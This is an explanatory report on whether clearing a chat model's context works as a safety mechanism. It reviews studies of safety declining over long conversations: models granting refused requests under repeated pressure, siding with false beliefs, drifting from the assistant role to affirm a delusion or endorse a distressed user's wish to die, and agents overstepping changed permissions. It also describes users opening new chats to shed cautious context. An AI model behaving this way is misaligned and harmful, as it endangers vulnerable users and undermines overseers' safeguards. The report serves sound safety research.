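# Do user-controlled context resets work as safety mechanisms for chat models?

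## What is a context reset, and what could it protect against?

A context reset is any act that removes all earlier turns of a conversation from what a chat model reads before writing its next reply. A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it. In products such as ChatGPT and Claude, people usually reset the context by opening a new chat, which is optional and takes a click or two.

Interest in resets as a safety mechanism comes from a worry that chat models behave less safely in long conversations. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones. If the accumulated text causes the unsafe behavior, removing it should help. But a "new chat" button leaves that to the user, who may be in no state to notice that anything has gone wrong.

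### How a chat model carries a conversation

A chat model is a large neural network. Its weights, the billions of numbers that its developers set during training, determine how it responds to a given text. The weights do not change while somebody chats with it. Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* that the major platforms never update them for an individual user. Some research prototypes do adjust their own weights, including one that Downes (2026) describes in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*.

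The same model answers the first message and the fortieth, but the text it receives is different. OpenAI tells developers that each request to its models is "independent and stateless", meaning that the model keeps nothing from one exchange to the next. The software therefore sends the earlier conversation again with each new message. In OpenAI's example, a developer who wants the model to follow a knock-knock joke has to send the opening lines along with the newest one. Some services store the conversation on their servers so that the developer doesn't have to resend it, but the model still reads all of it, and OpenAI still bills for every earlier word.

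Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, divides a turn into two phases. In the input phase, the model reads all the previous conversation and the current message. In the output phase, it writes a reply, which becomes part of the input for the next turn. By the tenth turn, the model is reading ten user messages and nine of its own replies.

All this text is the context. The context window is the maximum amount of text, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words), that a request and its reply can take up together. The newest models on paid Claude plans have windows of one million tokens, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, which equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages. A very long evening of typing fills a small part of that window.

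The context also holds text that the user did not type, such as the system prompt, a set of instructions that the provider or developer places before the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, the system prompt in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, loads first and the user never sees it. Messages from the system or developer are supposed to take precedence over the user's, according to OpenAI's *Create a conversation*. A new chat begins with the system prompt in place, so a context reset does not remove it.

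Persistent memory is information about a user that the product stores and supplies to the model in later chats, unless the user has turned memory off. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's memory can draw on details the user asked it to remember, past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail.

Why should old turns change new replies so much, if the weights stay fixed? Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, give one answer in mathematical form. Take a block of the network with weights W, a context C, and a current token x. Let Y be some stretch of the context, such as the first five turns. They prove that the block gives the same output in two cases: when it reads Y, and when Y is missing but the weights differ by a certain small amount ΔW. In simplified notation:

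f(W; C, x) = f(W + ΔW; C without Y, x)

The equation is an equivalence, and ΔW is zero wherever Y makes no difference to what the block computes. It is still useful to think of a long chat as a temporary retuning of the model. Because the computer never changes the actual weights, deleting the text undoes the retuning.

The context includes the model's own replies. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) attributes some of the errors in multi-turn conversations to models that guess early and then rely too heavily on their own wrong answers. An early warning or refusal also stays in the context, and might help keep later replies consistent with it.

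### Three ways to clear or shorten the context

| Mechanism | Who decides | What triggers it | What leaves the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-initiated reset | The user | The user opens a new chat | All earlier turns |
| Hard turn cap | The provider | The chat reaches a fixed number of turns | All earlier turns, before the user can continue |
| Automatic context pruning | The software | Usually the amount of text | Some earlier turns, or their exact wording |

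OpenAI gives the example of a user who has not slept for two nights and concludes that he is invincible and can drive around the clock. Suppose he asks for a route in turn 1, mentions the two nights without sleep in turn 2, and says he is invincible in turn 3. The model treats this as play and goes along with it, and turns 4 and 5 build on the idea. In turn 6, he asks how to stay alert at the wheel until morning. If nothing intervenes, the model processes that question together with everything before it, including its own playful agreement.

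In a user-initiated reset, the user opens a new chat before asking how to stay alert. The new context contains the system prompt, anything supplied by persistent memory, and his question. It no longer contains the model's earlier agreement or his remark about the two sleepless nights, which was the best reason to tell him not to drive. The reset also has no effect unless he thinks to open a new chat.

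A hard cap of five turns would stop him at the same point whether or not he thought to reset. The model's context would then be the same as after a voluntary reset, at least until he retyped or pasted in what he had said before. The first well-known case was the five-turn limit described in Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* (2023). Anthropic distinguishes two other kinds of limit. Usage limits make a user wait some hours but leave the chat as it was, while length limits apply when one chat has filled the context window. A length limit can force a new conversation, but only after hundreds of pages, and it exists because the window is finite.

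Automatic context pruning has several forms. The simplest drops the oldest text first, as claude.ai can do. If only the last few turns fitted in the window, the context would lose our driver's sleepless nights but keep his claim of invincibility. In compaction, a less crude form, the model writes a summary that replaces the older turns. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* explains the procedure for developers. The summary might record that the user has not slept and holds a dangerous belief about it, or it might record that he is planning a night drive and feels fit for it. The sixth reply could depend on which of these the model wrote.

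Neither would happen in a real six-turn chat, because the usual trigger for pruning is the amount of text. OpenAI lets a developer set a threshold, 200,000 tokens in its sample code, and the server compacts the conversation when it exceeds that length. Anthropic offers a similar threshold and also lets the developer's program request a summary at any time. The Claude app summarizes a chat when it nears the context window's limit, and the model can still consult the full history. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a narrower kind of pruning that clears only old tool results, such as the contents of files the model has opened. Developers mostly use these features to save space and keep answers accurate, so any effect on safety is a by-product.

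### What does not count as a reset

In this report, a context reset means deleting or truncating earlier turns so that the model no longer receives them. A verbal reset, such as typing "forget everything I said", only asks the model to ignore those turns, which stay in the context and which the software keeps sending. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) tests the difference. In one of its test dialogues, a user insists on a wrong answer to the question of whether toads are frogs, then writes "Reset the conversation. Ignore my earlier preference completely". The paper groups this message with other repairs that keep the full history, such as the user admitting the mistake or a corrective note in the system prompt. It puts deletion and truncation, which remove the user's pressure from the context, in a separate group.

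According to OpenAI, deleting a ChatGPT conversation removes it from the user's account, along with any data from connected apps that it contained, but memories saved from the conversation can remain. Starting a new chat clears the context but leaves the old conversation in the sidebar, where the user can reopen it and continue with all its earlier turns restored. An unpersonalised temporary chat comes closer to a blank start because it leaves out existing memories and custom instructions, though OpenAI may still make limited use of safety-relevant context in rare, high-risk situations.

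ChatGPT nudges people to take breaks during very long sessions, but a break doesn't reset the context. Someone who sleeps and returns to the same chat the next morning may well be calmer, but the model will still receive all of last night's conversation with their next message. Conversely, a user can reset the context and start typing again within seconds, as tired as before.

Programmers use the term a little differently. In Anthropic's account of coding agents (models that work through long tasks on their own), a context reset clears the entire window and starts a fresh agent, which then reads a handoff note on the state of the work. This meets the definition used here, but the note carries some of the old conversation into the new one, much as persistent memory does in ordinary chat.

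### The harms, and the users

A context reset could protect against three harms. The first is a weakened refusal, where a model declines a dangerous request early in a chat but later grants it or a close variant. The second is agreement with false beliefs, which ranges from sycophancy, the habit of siding with the user on something like the toad question, to reinforcing a delusion such as the driver's. The third is a poor response to a user in crisis. OpenAI says ChatGPT may correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but many messages later give an answer that goes against its safeguards. That case is also a weakened refusal, and the three harms often overlap.

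How much a reset can help with any of these problems depends on what the user wants. Some users came for help with an essay or a bad week and would start over if they noticed that the conversation had drifted. Others want harmful help, and they have no reason to clear the context if the model has become more permissive over forty turns. If the model becomes cautious instead, they may open a new chat to get rid of the history that made it cautious. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) addresses this problem, because a request can look harmless in a later chat if the signs of intent are all in an earlier one. OpenAI uses "safety summaries", which are short factual notes on earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use across chats for a limited time. These summaries deliberately keep some of the context that a reset would otherwise remove.

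Many users fit neither description well. A suicidal person who asks about methods is both seeking harmful help and in need of protection from it. The sleepless driver means no harm to anyone, but he is unlikely to protect himself by resetting a conversation he is enjoying.

### A simple model of protection

How much good a reset does, across all the people who use a product, depends on three quantities:

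protection = c × e × (1 − r)

Here c is the share of risky conversations that someone or something clears before the harm occurs, and e is the share of the risk in those conversations that clearing removes. Some of the removed risk may return, for instance because persistent memory restores the old material, or because the user pastes it in, reopens the old chat or steers the new one back to the same place. The share that returns is r. The result is the share of the total risk that the mechanism prevents.

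In a hypothetical set of 1,000 equally risky conversations, users clear 200 in time, so c is 0.2. Clearing removes 80% of the risk in each, which is equivalent to the full risk of 160 conversations. A quarter of that risk comes back, so the resets prevent the equivalent of 120 conversations' risk, or 12% of the total.

Because the factors multiply, a low value of any one limits the result. A reset that worked perfectly and permanently would still prevent only 5% of the risk if it reached 5% of the risky conversations. The three mechanisms are limited by different factors. With a user-initiated reset, c depends on the user. A hard turn cap raises c without relying on the user's choice, provided the harm comes after the cap, but it also raises r by giving people who wanted to continue a motive to rebuild what they lost. With pruning, c depends on whether the text gets long enough to trigger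 it before the harm occurs, and e depends on what the software drops. The same formula can cover a verbal reset if e is the effect of the request while the old turns remain.

The protection, e, can be negative. If the reset clears the one fact that would have made the model careful, as the driver's remark about sleep might have, the new chat is more dangerous than the old one.

The formula also treats every risky conversation as equally risky, although the risk varies. If the people who start over tend to be those in least danger, counting conversations overstates c. In the example, if the 200 cleared conversations hold only a tenth of the total risk, c should be 0.1, and the protection falls from 12% to 6%.

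## Do chat models become less safe as a conversation grows?

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards were less reliable in long conversations, and said that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as the back-and-forth grows. The post followed what the company called heartbreaking cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises. It gave no figures for how long a conversation has to be before the safeguards weaken, or how much they weaken.

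A model's weights stay fixed during a chat, so a decline in safety must come from the accumulated text. The cause could be the amount of text, the subject of the conversation, or pressure from a user who keeps asking. A user can bring the same subject and persistence to a new chat, so resets look most promising if length is the cause.

A long conversation can also be more likely to contain an unsafe reply simply because it has more replies. If every reply has a 1% chance of being unsafe, a conversation of 50 replies has about a 40% chance of containing at least one, even if the model never becomes less safe. Clearing the context would not help in that case. To tell whether the model does become less safe, researchers have to compare the rate of unsafe replies at different points in the conversation.

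### A user who keeps asking

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested three models whose weights anyone can download: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B. Each conversation ran for up to 51 replies and began with one of two harmful requests, either for specialized medical guidance that should come from a professional or for dangerous information about weapons. A second copy of the same model then played a user who kept pursuing the request. Llama Guard 4, an automatic safety classifier, labeled every reply safe or unsafe.

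They measure conversation length by "depth", which counts individual messages. The opening request is depth 0, so the model's replies have odd depths and the user's follow-ups have even ones. Depth 11 is the model's sixth reply, and depth 101 is its fifty-first.

For the short conversations, Salmani and Lewis generated two alternatives at every step, so each opening request grew into a tree with 2,048 complete paths. They repeated this with ten random seeds. Because such a tree doubles in size with every message, they followed single paths for the long conversations, 2,500 for each combination of model and request. The table shows the share of replies that the classifier labeled safe.

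| Model | Request | First reply | Sixth reply | Fifty-first reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

This is real deterioration, because the rates describe single replies at a given depth, not whole conversations. Most of it happens early. Averaged over the six rows, the safe share falls by 47 percentage points between the first reply and the sixth, and by only 19 more over the next 45 replies. A user who opens a new chat at turn 20 has already been through most of the decline.

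Safety also drops early in shorter medical tests. *TAF-MED* (2026) covers 4,000 three-turn conversations in which the user says they intend to treat themselves. Unsafe replies rose from 26.4% at the first turn to 63.0% at the second, then fell to 53.1% at the third. Of the 2,521 conversations with an unsafe second reply, 495 had a safe third reply. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, the median safety score fell from about 9.5 at the first turn to 6.5 at the second and 5.5 at the third. Models specialized for medicine did worse, scoring below 4.0 by the third turn.

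Salmani and Lewis also ran the classifier on the simulated user's messages. Those messages tended to become safer as the conversation went on, and after depth 30 to 40 the classifier rated roughly half or more of them safe for much of the remaining conversation. The model's replies still kept getting worse. If the model were reacting only to the latest message, its replies should have become safer as the user's messages did. Salmani and Lewis suggest that the history was responsible, since earlier demands, partial concessions and unsafe replies were still in the context.

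A message can look harmless in isolation and still pursue the original goal, for instance by asking the model to expand on its last point. The researchers say they did not set out to show that length alone causes the decline. The number of turns, the user's demands and the model's own concessions all grew together, and the experiment did not separate their effects.

Other limits affect how far the results generalize. A different judge might classify half-refusals and general medical information differently, and hostile material may affect the verdicts of a judge that reads the whole conversation. The models are small by current standards. Two requests cannot represent all harmful requests, and Salmani and Lewis do not use them to estimate how common the problem is.

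Salmani and Lewis had each model talk to a copy of itself, so part of the decline they found may come from that setup and might not appear with a human user. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate controversial topics for 20 turns. When both sides were copies of one model, the conversation drifted toward a style characteristic of that model, even after they replaced the for-and-against roles with neutral ones. They measured style and stance, not safety.

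### Drift without an attacker

Most people who have long conversations with a chatbot are not trying to break it, but its replies can still get worse. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), a model played a child in scenarios that touched on sensitive subjects. The quality of the tested models' replies often fell over the conversation, even for models that scored high on single messages. Stating the child's age raised the scores but did not significantly slow the fall.

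In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked inside the model for the cause of such changes. A language model first learns to continue all kinds of text, so it can write as many different characters. Developers then train it to play one of them, the helpful assistant. Lu and colleagues wanted to know how firmly it stays in that role.

They worked with activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each. Averaging the activations over the replies in which the model really took on the role gave one vector, a long list of numbers, for each character. They did the same for the model's ordinary behavior, and defined the Assistant Axis as a difference:

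axis = (average activation as the ordinary assistant) − (average activation across the role-played characters)

Any reply then has a position along this axis. A high value means the model's internal state resembles its normal assistant state, and a low value means it resembles its state when playing somebody else. The axis does not measure safety directly.

Lu and colleagues had other models play the user. They invented five users for each of four domains (coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI) and gave each user 20 topics, making 100 conversations per domain, each up to 15 turns long. The models being tested stayed close to the assistant end throughout the coding and writing conversations but moved well away from it in therapy and philosophy, although none of the simulated users was attempting a jailbreak. The pattern held for all three models tested (Gemma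 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) and for all three models that played the user.

The difference seems to come from the kinds of messages users send in each domain. Lu and colleagues converted 15,000 user messages into numerical representations of their meaning and found that these predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in the position of the next reply. Requests for a checklist, an edit or a technical explanation kept the model in its usual role, and a coding session consists largely of such requests. Emotional disclosures moved it away from that role. So did demands that it reflect on its own workings or describe what its experience is like, which make up much of a philosophical conversation about AI.

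Drift is not always harmful. Lu and colleagues used a role prompt and an unrelated question in the first turn to put the model somewhere along the axis, then asked a harmful question in the second. They combined 2,750 opening turns with 440 harmful questions. Harmful answers were very rare when the first reply was at the assistant end and more common the further it was from that end, but the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

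Their case studies include severe examples of drift. In one, Qwen at first hedged about its consciousness. The user kept insisting that there was more to it and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen eventually replied, "You're not losing touch with reality. You're touching the edges of something real". In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind.

In a third case, by contrast, a longer conversation made the model safer without a context reset. The opening message told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and at first it consistently answered unethical questions. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research. Qwen's internal state moved back toward the assistant persona. When the user next asked about getting a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs, even though the original role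 prompt was still in the context.

If the latest message largely determines where the model ends up, a person who opens a new chat and goes on confiding in the same way could soon bring about the same drift. The regression cannot settle whether the latest message matters this much, because each message was a response to everything before it, and Lu and colleagues did not test the same last message with the earlier ones removed. Their users were also simulated, and none of the three models was at the frontier or had reasoning switched on. A later section partly addresses the lack of real users by examining chat logs of delusional users.

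### Could developers fix the model instead?

A model that stays safe with the whole conversation in front of it has much less need of a reset. Lu and colleagues produced something close to this by intervening directly in the network. Their method, activation capping, sets a floor τ for the model's position along the axis:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation at one layer, v is the Assistant Axis, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along it. If the position is above τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If it is below, the formula adds just enough of v to raise it to τ. Capping several layers at once cut harmful replies to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no loss on four tests of general ability. When Lu and colleagues replayed the delusion case with the same user messages, the capped model hedged properly and nudged the user toward healthier behavior. They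 consider using the method in a real product an unsolved problem.

Providers have mostly relied on further training. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a new test set of long conversations about self-harm and suicide, based on real-world scenarios and chosen because models were likely to fail on them. OpenAI estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" on this set. The post doesn't define "reliability" or what counts as a "longer" conversation, and it doesn't give the number of conversations. Its chart compares two versions of GPT-5 on requests for self-harm instructions, and the caption states only that the newer version's safety "holds up better" as conversations lengthen.

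OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, has more detailed scores for the August 15 and October 3 versions. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's safety tests, published with its release.) The share of acceptable replies rose from 27.3% to 92.6% in conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, and from 80.5% to 89.0% for self-harm instructions. The tables do not separate long conversations from short ones, but OpenAI wrote in its GPT-5.1 system card that its offline tests are typically very long conversations seeded with bad replies from past models. If the October tests were built the same way, the update taught the model to recover even when earlier bad replies were still in the conversation. The scores probably overstate the improvement, because OpenAI built the new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly.

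In May 2026 OpenAI reported further gains within long single conversations, with safe responses improving by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. It did not give the rates before or after, or the length of the conversations, so the 50% figure is ambiguous. If the rate of safe responses rose by half, the old rate was at most 67%, since a higher one would have risen past 100%. If it rose by 50 percentage points, the old rate was at most 50%. In either case, the earlier model failed at least a third of these deliberately difficult tests. If instead half of the unsafe responses disappeared, the old rate could have been almost anything.

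OpenAI attributes the gain to a model that better recognizes when earlier parts of a conversation change the meaning of a later request, so the gain depends on text that a reset would remove. Safety summaries are a separate measure.

In late 2025, Anthropic tested recovery more directly by having newer models continue real conversations from the middle. The conversations were about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm, and users had shared them through a feedback button. Older Claude models had written the earlier replies, sometimes badly. Claude Opus 4.5 continued appropriately 91% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 73%, against 36% for the older Opus 4.1. The models all continued the same kind of troubled conversation, so the difference came from the model. This is good evidence that a model can respond appropriately despite a bad context.

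The same technique gave much weaker results on sycophancy. The three newest models corrected course in only 10%, 16.5% and 37% of cases. These low figures are hard to interpret because Anthropic used a broad set of old conversations without picking out those where something had gone wrong. Anthropic also attributes the figures partly to a trade-off between warmth and pushback. Haiku 4.5, the model that did best, could feel excessively argumentative to users.

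The problem persists in newer models. In its late-2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model replied harmlessly to 99.3% of single messages that posed a potential risk of suicide or self-harm. In multi-turn conversations on the same subject, it behaved appropriately in 60% (±14 percentage points). The other recent Claude models in the comparison scored between 54% and 69%.

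Some of that gap arises because a conversation passes only if the model behaves appropriately throughout, so each reply is another chance to fail. But if each reply had a 99.3% chance of being appropriate, it would take over 70 replies for the chance of a clean conversation to fall to 60%. The two tests also apply different standards. In the multi-turn version, a simulated user follows a script of objectives and tactics, and graders use a rubric specific to the subject. So we can't use the comparison to measure how much worse a given reply becomes late in a chat. But Anthropic's reviewers saw the model relax limits it had already set, and the company lists maintaining a safety judgment over a long conversation as an area for improvement.

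Those results are for the model without a system prompt. With the prompt used on claude.ai, the multi-turn score was 94%, with a margin of 7 points. The prompt closed most of the gap without removing any of the conversation.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports what it calls significant gains on conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent. In a separate test, automated attackers adjust their approach over several turns, and the model succeeds only if it resists every attempt. Astra did better than its predecessors on this test as well.

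### What does the damage?

Length on its own is the weakest of the three explanations. At the same number of turns, the Assistant Axis conversations drifted in therapy and philosophy but hardly at all in coding. *TAF-MED* gives a cleaner comparison because it includes different follow-ups at the same point. Among two-turn conversations with a safe first reply, the second reply was unsafe 79.9% of the time when the follow-up appealed to social comparison, and 21.5% of the time when it concerned pharmacies or acquiring the drug. A controlled comparison, described in the next section, also found no harm from neutral dialogue of the same length as the harmful dialogue.

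User pressure is the best-supported explanation for weakened refusals, since models that refused at first often complied after one or two more attempts, when the context was still short. Content seems to matter more for the reinforcement of delusions and for poor responses to distress, since the simulated therapy users didn't push for anything harmful. Pressure and content can be hard to separate in practice, as with the user who supplied both by telling Qwen that it was more than a pattern matcher.

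Length still contributes indirectly. A longer conversation gives the user more attempts and the model more chances to slip, and it leaves more of the model's own concessions in the context. Tests of OpenAI's "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra, suggest that length may also add risk beyond these repeated chances. Each agent worked through a first task, five or ten related ones and a last one, while what it was allowed to do often changed without notice. OpenAI flagged 8.6% of the shorter runs and 19.7% of the longer ones, mostly for moderate overstepping and never for a severe breach. If every task carried the same risk, going from seven tasks to twelve would raise the rate to only about 14%. This is a rough calculation about agents doing office work, and it may not hold for chats.

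On this evidence, the number of turns is a poor guide to when a conversation needs clearing. The second reply to someone determined to treat their own medical condition may well be riskier than the fifteenth reply in a coding session.

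## Does clearing the context restore safe behaviour?

A reset is useful only if the model then behaves as it would have without the old turns. Shnaidman tested this directly, though with wrong answers to quiz questions rather than dangerous advice. Removing the old turns restored every tested model's original behavior, while asking the model to ignore them usually did not.

### Pushing a wrong answer and taking it back

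To measure how far a conversation shifts a model's answers, Shnaidman used 500 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and 500 from MMLU-Pro, a harder one that covers many academic subjects. For each question, a program picked a wrong answer at random before any model saw the question. A scripted user then pushed that answer three times, first suggesting that it might be right, then claiming to be pretty sure, and finally insisting that it was definitely correct. The model replied each time, so the context included its own answers as well as the user's claims. The user then backed down, first half-heartedly and then with a full verbal reset.

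The same model also answered each question in a clean context, with no earlier conversation. Shnaidman recorded the probability that the model assigned to each option and defined a gap:

gap = P(pushed answer, after the repair) − P(pushed answer, in the clean context)

A gap of zero means the model is no more likely to give the pushed answer than it was at the start. The subtraction is necessary because models are prone to some wrong answers even without pushing.

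On TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, gave the wrong answer an average probability of 0.166 in the clean context. This rose to 0.897 after the strongest push and was still 0.665 after the verbal reset, a gap of 0.499 from the clean context. The reset had undone only about a third of the increase. When asked in the clean context who objectively makes the best burgers, the model chose the option that people disagree about this. After the user had pushed McDonald's and then withdrawn the claim, the model still chose McDonald's.

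The gap varied widely among the seven open-weight models. On TruthfulQA, four ended up within 0.06 of their clean behavior. For one of those four, Llama-3.1-8B, the pushed answer became less likely than it had been at the start. On MMLU-Pro, where the models' initial accuracy was lower, the gap ranged from 0.182 to 0.734. Across both benchmarks, the models chose the pushed answer 41.2% of the time after a verbal reset, compared with 9.9% after the same reset message without any earlier pressure.

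Shnaidman then compared eight ways of repairing the conversation across 14 model-benchmark pairs (seven models on two benchmarks). A pair counted as recovered only if it came very close to its clean behavior on five measures. For example, the gap had to be at most 0.025 in either direction, and accuracy could be at most one percentage point below its clean level.

| Repair | What the model still reads of the old turns | Pairs recovered, of 14 |
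|---|---|---|
| Verbal reset | Everything | 2 |
| User admits the mistake | Everything | 2 |
| Warning in the system prompt | Everything | 2 |
| Request to verify the answer | Everything | 3 |
| Neutral summary | Two short stand-in messages | 11 |
| Factual reconstruction | A note that earlier claims were unsupported | 12 |
| Truncation | Nothing | 14 |
| Deletion | Nothing | 14 |

The perfect scores in the last two rows of the table are unsurprising. After deletion, the model receives exactly the same prompt as in the clean context, and the scoring involves no randomness, so the answers of any model with fixed weights would match. Truncation produces the same prompt plus an instruction to ignore earlier preferences, which have already been removed.

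Saying "I was wrong earlier" would settle the matter with most people, but it restored clean behavior in only two of 14 pairs. The criterion is strict, but it detects real damage. After the verbal reset, Qwen2.5-7B had a gap of only 0.011 on TruthfulQA but still failed because its accuracy had dropped from 70.0% to 66.6%.

The neutral summary worked well, but it was a fixed text that didn't include the answer being pushed. In deployed products, the model usually writes the summary itself, which is a harder test that a later section covers.

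### How much has to go?

Shnaidman tested whether a user could remove only the worst part of a conversation and keep the rest, using five pairs with large gaps and always ending with the same verbal reset. The average gap was 0.462 with the full history in place. Removing the most insistent message reduced it to 0.408, removing the two most insistent reduced it to 0.278, and removing all three reduced it to 0.001. So the mildest message, which suggested that the answer might be X and asked the model to reconsider, was enough, together with the model's reply, to keep 60% of the original gap.

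The damage came from what the conversation contained. When Shnaidman replaced the pressure with the same number of neutral turns, the average gap over all 14 pairs fell from 0.303 to −0.007. But merely mentioning the wrong answer did some harm. The gap was 0.165 after a remark that some people bring it up when discussing the question, and 0.072 after a statement that it was incorrect or unsupported. In both cases the model had replied only that it would stick to the facts. A repair that keeps a record of the false claim may therefore leave some of the harm in place, even if it labels the claim as false.

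The experiment cannot separate the effect of the user's pressure from the model's tendency to stay consistent with its earlier answers, because the context contained both the pressure and the answers. Much smaller gaps appeared when the claim had only been mentioned, which suggests that the model doesn't need to have endorsed the claim for a gap to appear.

Adding good information worked far better than asking the model to disregard bad information. When Shnaidman left all the pressure in place and added a block of trusted evidence, accuracy rose from 36.8% to 92.9%. This is a best case because the evidence came from the benchmark's own answer key, and a user sliding into a delusion has no equivalent. A provider can still add its own text. The claude.ai system prompt, which closed most of the gap in Anthropic's multi-turn tests, may work in a similar way.

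A single message can correct some kinds of drift. *ContextEcho* (2026) examined long coding sessions, in which some models lost their usual assistant tone, either almost at once or after tens of steps. One anchoring message largely restored that tone across 23 models from 10 organizations. Tone may be easier to correct than a belief that the model has repeatedly affirmed.

A verbal reset can fail to remove the influence of a false claim, but it can also make a model abandon a sound conclusion. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tested ten open-weight models on a simple rule, which was to choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has it, the one with the highest score. When one candidate had both and the user then withdrew the priority, that candidate was still the right choice on score, but accuracy fell from 100% to 46.7%. When the withdrawal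 made another candidate the right choice, the models were correct 93.1% of the time. They seem to have taken the withdrawal as a hint that the answer should change. Instructions to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy by only about 3 percentage points on average across this and three other datasets.

### Getting lost without any pressure

An everyday conversation can go wrong even when nobody is pushing a false claim, if the user explains a task bit by bit and the model commits to an answer too early. Laban and colleagues tested this by splitting complete instructions into pieces. In one of the original problems, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the details over the following turns. A model that answers when it knows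 only the hourly rate and the target will say three hours, but the correct answer is five because some snowballs melt.

"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" reports more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and summaries. When the instruction was split across several turns, average performance was 39% lower than when the model received it all at once. Models given all the pieces together as a list kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the splitting itself didn't cause the drop. The scoring favoured the multi-turn version, since a model got credit for its best answer at any turn.

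Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times and found that most of the loss was in consistency. The best runs were only about 15% worse than the best runs with a complete instruction, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. The effect appeared even in conversations of two turns.

They also tried two repairs that leave the old conversation in place. In one, the user repeats all the earlier pieces at every turn. In the other, the user repeats everything once, in a final message. These are the average scores on four of the tasks:

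| How the model received the task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, earlier pieces repeated each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, all pieces repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

In both the second and last rows, the model receives a single message containing every piece. In the last row it also reads the earlier conversation, and GPT-4o scores about 14 points lower and GPT-4o-mini about 18 points lower. This resembles Shnaidman's comparison between a verbal reset and deletion. The restatement helps, but the old turns still lower the scores while they remain in the context.

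Laban and colleagues advise users to start a new conversation and repeat the same information. They suggest first asking the model to consolidate everything the user has told it so far, then taking the result to the new chat. They acknowledge that part of the benefit would be luck, because the model's answers vary between attempts and a new chat is another attempt.

### A dispute about the cause

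Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, accept that the drop is real but explain it differently. They argue that guessing early is reasonable for a model trained to be helpful, and that the problem arises when the model misreads what the user means. For instance, it may take the next detail as approval of its last answer when the user meant it as a correction.

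One study used four tasks with clear right answers and gave the pieces of each request in a logical order, which should have made the tasks easier. GPT-5.2's score still fell from 92.7% to 48.5%. The study then added a "mediator", a model that reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request, guided by rules drawn from earlier failures and successes. This raised GPT-5.2's score to 72.6%. For GPT-4o-mini, the mediator raised the score from 53.6% to 73.9%, compared with 54.7% for an ordinary summary and 56.5% for a system that stored facts about the user.

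These results fit both the paper's explanation and the one it rejects. The answering model receives only the rewritten request, so the mediator both clears the context and clarifies the user's meaning. The experiment can't show which of the two produced the gain.

Liu and colleagues also argue that bigger models and better training cannot solve the problem alone, because the user has left out information the model needs. But missing information can't fully explain the failures in these tests, where the user has supplied everything by the last turn and models do well when the same pieces arrive together. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports a training method that recovered 75–100% of the lost performance. In a study of systems that look up documents before answering, *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), at least one model kept nearly all of its single-turn performance.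 If developers can fix the weakness through training, users will have less need to restart.

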